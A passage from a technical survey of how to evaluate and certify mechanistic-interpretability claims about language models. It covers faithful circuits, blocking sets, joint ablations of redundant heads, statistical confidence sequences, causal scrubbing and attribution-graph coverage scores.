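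| Blocking-set search | List blocking sets and compute a circuit from them | Grows steeply with the size of the sets | Cardinally minimal, if faithfulness is monotonic and the list is long enough |

On the XOR network, the greedy searches remove $v_6$ and then stop with five parts, whatever order they follow. A single part would be enough, but finding it requires removing two parts at once, which these searches never do.

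One greedy pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. In that case, a part that can't be removed at one step can't be removed later either, when the circuit is smaller.

### From blocking sets to circuits and back

Monotonicity also links circuits to blocking sets. One set hits another if they share at least one component. Hadad and colleagues prove that a smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Likewise, a smallest set that hits every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set.

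The first example confirms this. C belongs to both minimal blocking sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, so the single component C is enough to hit every blocking set. {C} is also the smallest circuit. Conversely, a set that hits both {C} and {A, B} must contain C and either A or B. The smallest such sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, the minimal blocking sets.

This works for any set of components. If the set contains no member of some blocking set, it can't produce the behavior, because every circuit that produces it uses a member of that blocking set. If the set contains a member of every blocking set, the components outside it don't form a blocking set, so the behavior survives their removal.

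A complete list of blocking sets is rarely available, but even a partial list gives a lower bound on the size of a circuit, because every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if three blocking sets share no components, a faithful circuit needs at least three components. The bound can be false if the list includes a set that isn't actually blocking, whereas omitting a blocking set only weakens it.

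Hadad and colleagues search for blocking sets by testing all single components, then pairs, then triples, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After each size, they compute a smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far, and test whether it is faithful. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the set is itself faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

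They tried this on a 34-neuron network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 50 images and testing sets of up to three neurons, which meant up to 6,579 sets per image. A circuit counted as faithful if it kept the correct digit's score within 2.0 of the full network's score throughout a small range of inputs and replacement values, which they checked with a formal verifier.

The lower bound never exceeded the size of any circuit they found. In some runs, the greedy pass found a circuit exactly as large as the bound, so no smaller one was possible. In others, the set computed from the blocking sets was itself faithful. The search was the slowest they compared, even on this tiny network.

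### When adding a part breaks the circuit

Components that oppose the output can make faithfulness non-monotonic. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. Two of them compute ReLU, a function that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x = x .$$

The third unit alone is faithful. Adding the first changes the output to $2x$, and adding the second as well restores it to $x$. Counterweights in a language model could have the same effect if a circuit includes them but not the components they oppose.

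*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal improved language models' performance, in three model families and on four benchmarks.

The XOR network shows how the lower bound fails without monotonicity. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ from the full network changes its output, so a researcher who assumed monotonicity would record five blocking sets with one member each. Hitting all five sets takes five parts, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that no circuit can have fewer. But $v_1$ alone is faithful. The five sets aren't blocking sets, because removing more parts can restore the output.

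If faithfulness is monotonic, one joint ablation that stops the behavior proves that the ablated set is blocking. If it is not monotonic, the ablation shows only that the behavior stops when those components are missing and all the others are running.

Hadad and colleagues can guarantee monotonicity for a strict version of the faithfulness test. The circuit must match the model on every input in one region, even when the ablated parts are set to the values they take together on any input in a second region that contains the first. The guarantee also requires the activations to be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if one group of parts can take certain values on one input and another group can take certain values on a second, some input must produce both sets of values together. Under these conditions, adding a part to the circuit can't cause a new failure, because the part only takes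 values that the test already allowed when the part was ablated.

Redundant parts make the last requirement hard to meet. The two ReLU units always have the same value, so no input can set one to 1 and the other to 0. Even the strict test isn't monotonic for that network. The third unit passes alone because the replacement values of the other two always cancel, but adding the first unit to the set makes it fail. Components that do the same job in a trained model probably have correlated values too, so the guarantee is least likely to apply to redundant behaviors, which are the ones that require joint tests.

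### How many sets there are to test

Testing every possible set quickly becomes impossible. The table shows the number of sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small and how long testing them all would take at an assumed 100 tests per second.

| Heads removed together | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.4 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 81 minutes |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 2 days |
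| 8 | About 4 trillion | About 1,200 years |

Dividing a model into finer units greatly increases the number of sets to search. Oskin divided one model into 46,080 neurons and attention channels, which form more than a billion pairs. A search limited to small sets may also miss the redundancy that matters, since GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on 71% of IOI prompts after losing 11 name movers and backups.

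A cleverer search can avoid many of these tests, but it can only help so much. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of them efficiently. Even approximate answers can be hard to compute. These are worst-case results, so finding circuits in a particular model may be easier.

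The common shortcut is to test heads one at a time and then try combinations of the most promising ones. As *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* acknowledges, this can exclude heads that matter only in combination, so a failed search doesn't show that there was nothing to find.

### What an assessor can accept

A developer who can't search every set of parts can still show that removing a particular set stops a behavior, and measure what else the removal damages. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives an example for copying from earlier in the prompt, a behavior researchers usually attribute to induction heads. Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to estimate which heads can pass information to one another, then grouped the heads accordingly. One group of 30 contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads.

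To measure copying, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The copying gain, which is how much lower the model's average prediction loss is on the repeat, was 12.40 nats in the intact model. The table shows how much of this gain disappeared when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. The controls are random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set being tested.

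| Heads ablated | Gain lost | Gain lost, median control | Extra loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| 1 previous token head | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Previous token head and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Wang found that removing the previous token head alone did little damage, and so did removing the other 24 heads without it. Removing one of the random control sets for the 24 did more damage than removing the 24 themselves, destroying 36.1% of the gain. Removing all 25 heads together destroyed 72.9%, so the 24 probably include substitutes for the previous token head. Testing heads one at a time would have missed this. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, while removing the whole group of 47 destroyed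 93.4%.

Removing the 30 heads nearly stops copying on random tokens, leaving 5.3% of the copying gain. It also raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 40%. Some of that increase in loss is unavoidable, because copying helps to predict ordinary text. An assessor would want to compare the increase with the one from removing 30 random heads, and to see results on tasks that don't involve copying.

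The group may also be larger than necessary. Restoring its heads one at a time would take only 30 tests and show which heads can be left out of the claim.

Side effects matter because removing enough of any model will stop almost any behavior. In GPT-2 large, the group contained 184 of 720 heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than 100. Removing the group therefore reveals very little about copying in particular. A small set can be just as uninformative if every task depends on it. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, all six of Li and Subramani's tasks share three heads, and one of them is an attention sink, a head that attends mostly to a fixed position such as the start of the text.

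The developer should measure side effects on data that was not used to choose the set. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads from three models and reduced their reproduction of memorized text by 44% to 94%, so none of the sets it removed fully blocked the behavior. Different selection rules led to different sets. The models' general performance held up, but the paper measured it on the same benchmark it had used to identify the heads as redundant.

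Removing more components can destroy less of a behavior. In Pythia-160M, removing 22 heads from Wang's group destroyed 92.1% of the copying gain, but removing the group's three induction heads as well reduced the figure to 86.2%. If the criterion were a loss of at least 90%, the smaller set would pass and the larger one would fail. A certificate should therefore cover only the exact set the developer tested.

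A developer can also certify that a behavior survives the removal of any set of parts up to a stated size. For GPT-2 small, checking every head and every pair of heads takes 10,440 tests. The claim should state the type of ablation, the inputs and the unit tested, and it doesn't extend to larger sets or finer components. A small size limit can be misleading. In Wang's tests on GPT-2 small, removing the 100 neurons with the strongest connections to the induction heads destroyed only 0.6% of the copying gain, but removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

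## Putting a confidence interval on a causal claim

Most of the effects reported so far, such as the 94.7% loss of copying gain, are averages over a limited number of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that circuit studies seldom report one.

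Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives confidence intervals for the average score over the declared distributions of inputs and interventions. Each test draws one input and one intervention at random, runs the model and records a score between 0 and 1.

### How many tests an average needs

If the tests are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error whatever the scores look like. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one if the number of tests is at least

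$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln 40 = 3.689$. Keeping the error within 0.05 therefore takes $3.689/0.005$, or 738 tests, and keeping it within 0.01 takes $3.689/0.0002$, or 18,445. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model.

Some scores must be clipped to the range from 0 to 1. On IOI, Asiaee measured the fraction of the margin restored by giving heads their normal activations in a run on an altered prompt, and counted any value above 1 as 1. This can hide missing counterweights, because a circuit that overshoots the model's margin without them still gets a perfect score.

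### Checking results as they arrive

The formula assumes that the evaluator chose $n$ in advance. In practice, evaluators often check the results every few hundred tests and stop when the results look good. Each extra check raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. With ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal distribution, that chance is about 14% for five evenly spaced checks and about 19% for ten, and with unlimited checks a miss is certain.

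A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tests, that all contain the true value with 95% probability. The evaluator can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among all possible looks, giving the $n$th look a share of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Each look at the data gets a share of the allowed error probability, and the shares add up to $\delta$. At each look, we apply Hoeffding's inequality with that look's share. This requires many more tests.

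| Error | Tests if $n$ is fixed in advance | Tests with a Hoeffding sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 889 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 4,172 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | About 139,400 |

Asiaee reduces this penalty with a second kind of sequence, based on betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars.

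This works especially well when the scores vary little. Suppose every test gives a perfect score of 1, and the gambler bets against $m = 0.95$ with the largest stake Asiaee allows. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 1.025$, so the total passes 20 dollars after 122 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying 0.95 for a perfect score took 125 tests with the betting sequence and 4,172 with the Hoeffding sequence. Asiaee also checked a 95% betting sequence after every ten tests and stopped when it first seemed to exclude a chosen value. The sequence still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

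### Searching for failures without distorting the average

An evaluator who finds a failure will usually want to try similar interventions, but a plain average would then overstate how common failures are. Asiaee's solution is to draw most tests from the declared distribution $\Pi$ and a share $\alpha$ from a distribution $\tilde q$ that favors suspected failures. The evaluator then multiplies each score by a weight:

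$$w(I) = \frac{\Pi(I)}{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi(I) + \alpha\,\tilde q(I)} .$$

Suppose removing one pair of heads makes up 1% of $\Pi$, and the evaluator reserves 30% of tests for that pair and draws the rest from $\Pi$. The pair then appears in $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3$, or 30.7%, of tests, each with a weight of $0.01/0.307 = 0.033$. All other tests have a weight of $1/0.7 = 1.43$. With these weights, the pair again counts for 1% of the average.

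The weights make targeted sampling valid, but it didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's experiments. Showing that one simplified network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with plain random sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. Certifying that another network's fidelity was above 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with plain random sampling and 3,800 with the adaptive sampler. Each median comes from only five runs.

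The average may be the wrong target for finding out whether a system has any serious failure. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for that question that remain valid even when the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next test and decides when to stop along the way.

### What the intervals could and couldn't settle

Asiaee first tried the method on the digit-recognition network mentioned earlier, after reducing a layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each test replaced some of the units' values with those from another image, then compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

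| Simplification | Agreement, a tenth of units swapped | Tests to certify 0.90 (betting) | Agreement, half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 0.521 |

No simplification could be certified at 0.90 when half the units were swapped. The distribution of interventions also affects which methods the data can distinguish. The first two methods differ by 0.006 when a tenth of the units are swapped, far less than the Hoeffding sequence's margin of 0.034 after 10,000 tests. When half are swapped, they differ by 0.13 and their intervals don't overlap.

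The type of interval matters too. Asiaee compared merging with random removal on the same tests, with half the units swapped, and found a difference of 0.033. That is smaller than the Hoeffding margin of 0.067 but larger than the betting margin of 0.016, so only the betting interval shows which method is better.

On IOI, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads, whose average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin of error was about 0.070, too wide to separate any of the circuits, while the betting margin of error was about 0.005. The three name movers alone recovered 0.964 of the model's IOI margin, and certifying that they recover at least 0.90 took 110 tests. But removing them from the intact model lowers that margin by only 5% to 11%. The certificate covers what these heads can restore, and a narrower interval would not help show that the model needs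 them. Asiaee also warns that the method estimates a chosen score reliably but can't establish that the score captures the mechanism.

### Close calls and best-looking candidates

The number of tests needed also depends on how close a claim is to being false. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that certifying a claim with error probability $\alpha$ takes at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ tests on average, where $D$ measures how much information each test provides for distinguishing the model from the nearest one for which the claim is false.

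For a claim that a particular set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true success rate and 90%. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the true rate is 95%, $D$ is 0.0167 and the minimum is about 180 tests. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. He and colleagues used their theory to predict how many tests they would need to certify claims about circuits in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and for about nine in ten, the number of tests fell within the predicted range.

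Choosing the best of many candidates creates another problem, because the winner's score is probably too high. He et al. showed this on six models with the GPT-2 small architecture, for which they had computed the success rate of every subset of 14 heads. When they scored all the subsets on the same 100 prompts and took the results at face value, they accepted false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time.

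A simple correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses it to bound the error when someone picks the best of many descriptions of a neuron. For the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the correction raises the number of tests needed per pair for an error of 0.05 from 738 to 2,586. Each pair needs its own ablation runs, so testing them all would take about 27 million runs.

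### What an average hides

A mean recovery of 0.95 could mean that a circuit recovers 95% of the margin on every input, or that it recovers the full margin on 95% of inputs and none on the other 5%. The mean does limit how common bad results can be, so at most 10% of inputs can have a recovery of 0.5 or less. But we can't tell from the mean which inputs those are.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output probabilities and the full model's on a million pairs of normal and altered prompts per task. The table shows the results when the altered prompts were matched to the normal ones as in the original studies.

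| Circuit | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python docstring | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The sentences on which the IOI circuit failed were ordinary. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to someone after an outing with Stephen. The model correctly predicted "Stephen", while the circuit scored "Jacob" much higher. Many of the worst failures involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit may be inactive until a romantic object appears. The year circuit had no comparable failures.

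*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different gap in the same IOI circuit, which usually fails to reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. With mean ablation, the circuit's average faithfulness was 0.956, and it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2% of the prompts the model got wrong. The 95% interval for this gap was 82.0 to 86.6 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain it. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared prompts on which the model was about equally decisive.

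An overall agreement rate would almost completely hide the circuit's low agreement with the model on errors. In a separate set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, or 0.9%. At that error rate, a circuit with the same agreement rates on errors and correct answers would match the model on 98.8% of prompts. Parts that barely affect the average can still determine what happens in unusual cases. When Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 points.

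Some apparent failures on individual inputs come from how the score is calculated. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a measure that divides the circuit's error by the size of the model's effect on each prompt. On one prompt, this measure rose from 0.267 to about 80 as the circuit grew. Such extreme values usually occurred where the model's effect was close to zero, while the error before division tended to be larger on prompts with larger effects. This criticism doesn't apply to the two studies above, which compared output probabilities and chosen answers directly. It does apply to Asiaee's recovery score, which also divides by an effect on each prompt, although clipping limits the distortion.

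Wu and colleagues also found that circuits differ between sentence templates, sometimes with almost no overlap, so an interval for one mixture of templates can't be assumed to hold for another. When Rai and colleagues tested transfer between variants of a task, they accounted for sampling error by counting a failure only when it exceeded the variation they got by resampling the test prompts.

### When no test fails

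For rare failures, it is better to count them than to average a score. Suppose that a failure means the circuit chooses a different name from the model, and that $n$ independent tests produce none. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

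Fifty-nine tests without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%, and about 300 bound it at 1%. Bounding it at one in a million takes about three million tests. If one of those tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million. Much lower bounds require a proof that covers all inputs or a method for estimating rare events.

The tests have to be independent. In another experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any altered prompt to go with any normal one, and combined 1,000 of each to make a million pairs. Those pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts, so they suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. If none of the pairs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, rather than the three in a million that a million independent tests would support.

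### Formal tests of whole circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three ideal properties of a circuit. Equivalence means that the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. Independence means that the model's performance after the circuit is removed is unrelated to its original performance. Minimality means that every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random.

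| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed still did better than chance. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. It failed the independence test, which fits the evidence for redundancy, since the rest of the model still carried information about the task after Shi and colleagues removed the whole circuit.

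On the first two tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't reveal a difference, and that is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues did report this for their finding that circuits for common and rare words are interchangeable. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and was more likely to miss smaller ones.

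### Joint removals have to be part of the claim

When a behavior is redundant, a confidence interval can be narrow and valid but describe the wrong quantity. In GPT-2 small, removing one of the 11 name movers and documented backups lowers the IOI margin by an average of 0.06, or 2.4%. An evaluator who declared single removals as the interventions could estimate this average as precisely as the budget allowed, but no number of single removals would show that removing all 11 lowers the margin by 51%.

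Removing random combinations of heads doesn't solve the problem. If each test removes each head independently with probability one half, only 1 in 2,048 tests on average removes all 11 together, and that test also removes about half of the other heads. With a removal probability of one tenth, only 1 in 100 billion tests removes all 11.

The evaluator therefore has to specify which sets of parts matter when removed together, for example by using conditional co-ablation to find likely backups. Each set should have its own interval, since an average over all of them could hide the one whose removal stops the behavior. With five sets and the permitted 5% total chance of error divided equally among them, a margin of error of 0.05 requires 1,060 tests per set. If the evaluator chose the sets by looking at ablation results, these tests should use new prompts.

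## Reporting how much of the computation is explained

Even with a narrow confidence interval, a figure such as "90% explained" is ambiguous, because researchers use the phrase for at least four quantities:

- the share of the output effect, such as the part of the margin that the explained components produce
- the share of activation variance, which is how much of the variation in the model's internal vectors the explanation reproduces
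- the share of inputs on which the explanation works
- the share of the model's components that the explanation includes

### One explanation, four percentages

Suppose a researcher tests a model with 100 components on 100 prompts. Component A writes a value with a variance of 1,000 across prompts, but the output doesn't depend on it. Component B adds 1 to the margin on 90 of the prompts and nothing on the other 10, where a group of ten components adds 11. The remaining 88 components do nothing. The margins add up to $90 \times 1 + 10 \times 11 = 200$. If A, B and the group write in perpendicular directions, the total variance is the sum of their variances.

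| Explained part | Output effect | Activation variance | Inputs | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1% |
| B | 45% | 0.01% | 90% | 1% |
| The group of ten | 55% | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |

A researcher who has explained only B could truthfully report any of the four numbers in its row.

Something close to component A exists in real models. Many language models produce a few unusually large internal values, called massive activations, which can put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to the scores of sparse autoencoders. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

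$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w}.$$

In GPT-2, $w$ was 0.97 and the autoencoder explained 99.6% of the total variance, so it missed about $0.004/0.03$, or 13%, of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Massive activations also distort rankings of features by ablation effect. An autoencoder can rebuild the dominant direction from several features whose components in other directions cancel. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Removing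 the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards largely fixed this.

A part with little variance can also have a large effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that split a model's internal vector for a concept into two parts. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

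The share of components needed to reproduce a model's output depends on which part of the output matters. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of its output distribution, which covers the most likely next tokens. This result may not hold for unlikely tokens, which may matter more for safety.

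### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure how much of a behavior an explanation preserves. An explanation of what each part of a model computes implies that certain changes to those parts shouldn't affect the behavior. For example, if a head registers only whether a name has appeared before, then replacing its output with its output on any other prompt where the answer is the same should work just as well.

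Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation allows. It works backward from the output and replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the explanation treats as equivalent. Parts that the explanation leaves out get values from unrelated inputs. The usual score compares prediction losses:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

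where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the model's loss is 2, the shuffled loss is 10 and the scrubbed loss is 4, the explanation recovers 75%.

This is a stricter test than keeping a circuit and ablating the rest, because it also checks the explanation's claims about the parts inside the circuit. Chan and colleagues used it to refine their accounts of how a small language model continues repeated text and how another small model checks whether parentheses balance.

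A high score can still mislead. An explanation that allows no replacements leaves the model unchanged and scores 100%, so the score means little without a description of how much the explanation rules out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat accuracy (how well an explanation fits the data) and precision (how narrowly it constrains what the data could be) as separate virtues. The average loss can also stay the same when the scrubbed model makes mistakes on different prompts from the original model. Comparing the two models' outputs prompt by prompt would reveal this.

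### Features plus an error term

Heads and neurons often serve several unrelated purposes, so many researchers prefer to describe a model in terms of learned features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h = c + \sum_i z_i D_i + e,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $D_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $z_i$ are zero. The error $e$ is whatever the features miss, so the equation always holds exactly, however poor the features are.

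Explanations built from features can therefore depend heavily on the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example from subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Circuits of about 100 features explained most of the behavior, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

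*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of features trained to imitate them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features, the replacement model for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

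To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back and freeze the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt. Adding the errors back guarantees this match, so it doesn't show that the two models work the same way.

### What attribution-graph scores measure

An attribution graph maps this corrected replacement model for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

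$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) defines the two scores. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens instead of at errors.

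Replacement is usually lower than completeness because errors can enter at every step of a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features, completeness is 0.80. A path with two steps then avoids errors 64% of the time, and a path with four steps 41% of the time. Multiplying in this way gives values close to the figures in *Circuit Tracing*, which compares a cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer.

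| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length | Replacement predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.40 |

*Circuit Tracing* lists the scores beside graphs of one example prompt and the path lengths beside graphs of another, so their close agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, the agreement suggests that the cross-layer version scores much higher on replacement mainly because its paths are shorter. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their features can shorten a path by merging steps that the original model carries out one after another, which makes the graph easier to read but less faithful.

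A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence starts at error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call this "dark matter" and attribute it partly to dictionaries that are too small to hold every concept the model represents. In one of their examples, a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Coverage was worst on the scrambled words, the kind of unusual input that a safety claim has to address. Almost all the nodes on those words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

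The scores also exclude what the graph omits by design. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model had picked the option marked as correct but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Pruning lowers coverage further. On one prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to the 55 that the default setting keeps lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

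The newest scores are higher, but they come from different models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance. The 10-million-feature transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, so it apparently reproduced activations better, even though its replacement score was lower.

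The same mismatch appears within a single model. Der and colleagues built graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of autoencoder. The autoencoder with the highest completeness and replacement scores reconstructed activations slightly worse than the standard one, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162. Both scores also rose with conversation length, for reasons that remain unclear, so a fair comparison needs prompts of similar length.

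A graph with good scores may still predict interventions badly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the most active features at each position. In five pairs of public autoencoders for small models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the total change, measured by squared size. A standard graph can't show these switches because it holds the original set of active features fixed.

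On one pair, recalculating the selection cut the typical error in the predicted features from 0.739 to 0.121, where an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change. But these better feature predictions gave worse predictions of the model's preference between singular and plural verbs.

### An exact accounting and a test that failed

Gao and Gao's study of how Qwen3-4B labels sentences from examples shows how much an accounting can differ from a test. Their accounting splits the margin into the direct effects of every attention head and MLP block, and these effects add up to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats. On prompts with an average margin of 0.68, attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 and attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, while the late MLP blocks subtracted 0.11.

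This decomposition assigns every unit of the answer to a component, but it would do the same for any transformer, even one nobody understood, because the residual stream is a sum. The small error confirms only that the researchers measured the parts correctly.

To test the explanation, they kept the late MLP blocks and the 67 heads they had assigned a role. They replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The table shows the margin in nats for two kinds of made-up label: symbols such as "foo" and rare words such as "zorp".

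| Heads kept | Replacement values | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| 67 named heads | Averages over natural text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| Random set of the same size | Averages over natural text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| None | Averages over natural text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named heads | From another prompt with the same labels | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | From another prompt with the same labels | −0.10 | 0.16 |
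| None | From another prompt with the same labels | −0.14 | 0.19 |
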